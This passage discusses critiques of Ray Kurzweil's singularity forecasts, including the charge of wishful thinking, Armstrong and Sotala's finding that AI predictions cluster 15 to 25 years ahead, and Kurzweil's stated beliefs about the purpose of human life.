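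Horgan also suggests that the forecasts are wishful thinking. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he forecasts for the singularity, so he might live to see it. Armstrong and Sotala checked whether people in general predict that human-level AI will arrive late in their own expected lifetimes, and found no such tendency. They found instead that predictions clustered 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of who made them or when. Wishful thinking explains Good's and Vinge's forecasts especially poorly, since both thought the machines might exterminate humanity.

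Some of Kurzweil's statements express beliefs about the purpose of human life rather than forecasts. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers" and that expanding how we think is the definition of being human. No experiment could show that he is wrong about that purpose. Accepting or rejecting this belief does not commit a reader to any view of his forecasts about computers or his dates for the brain.
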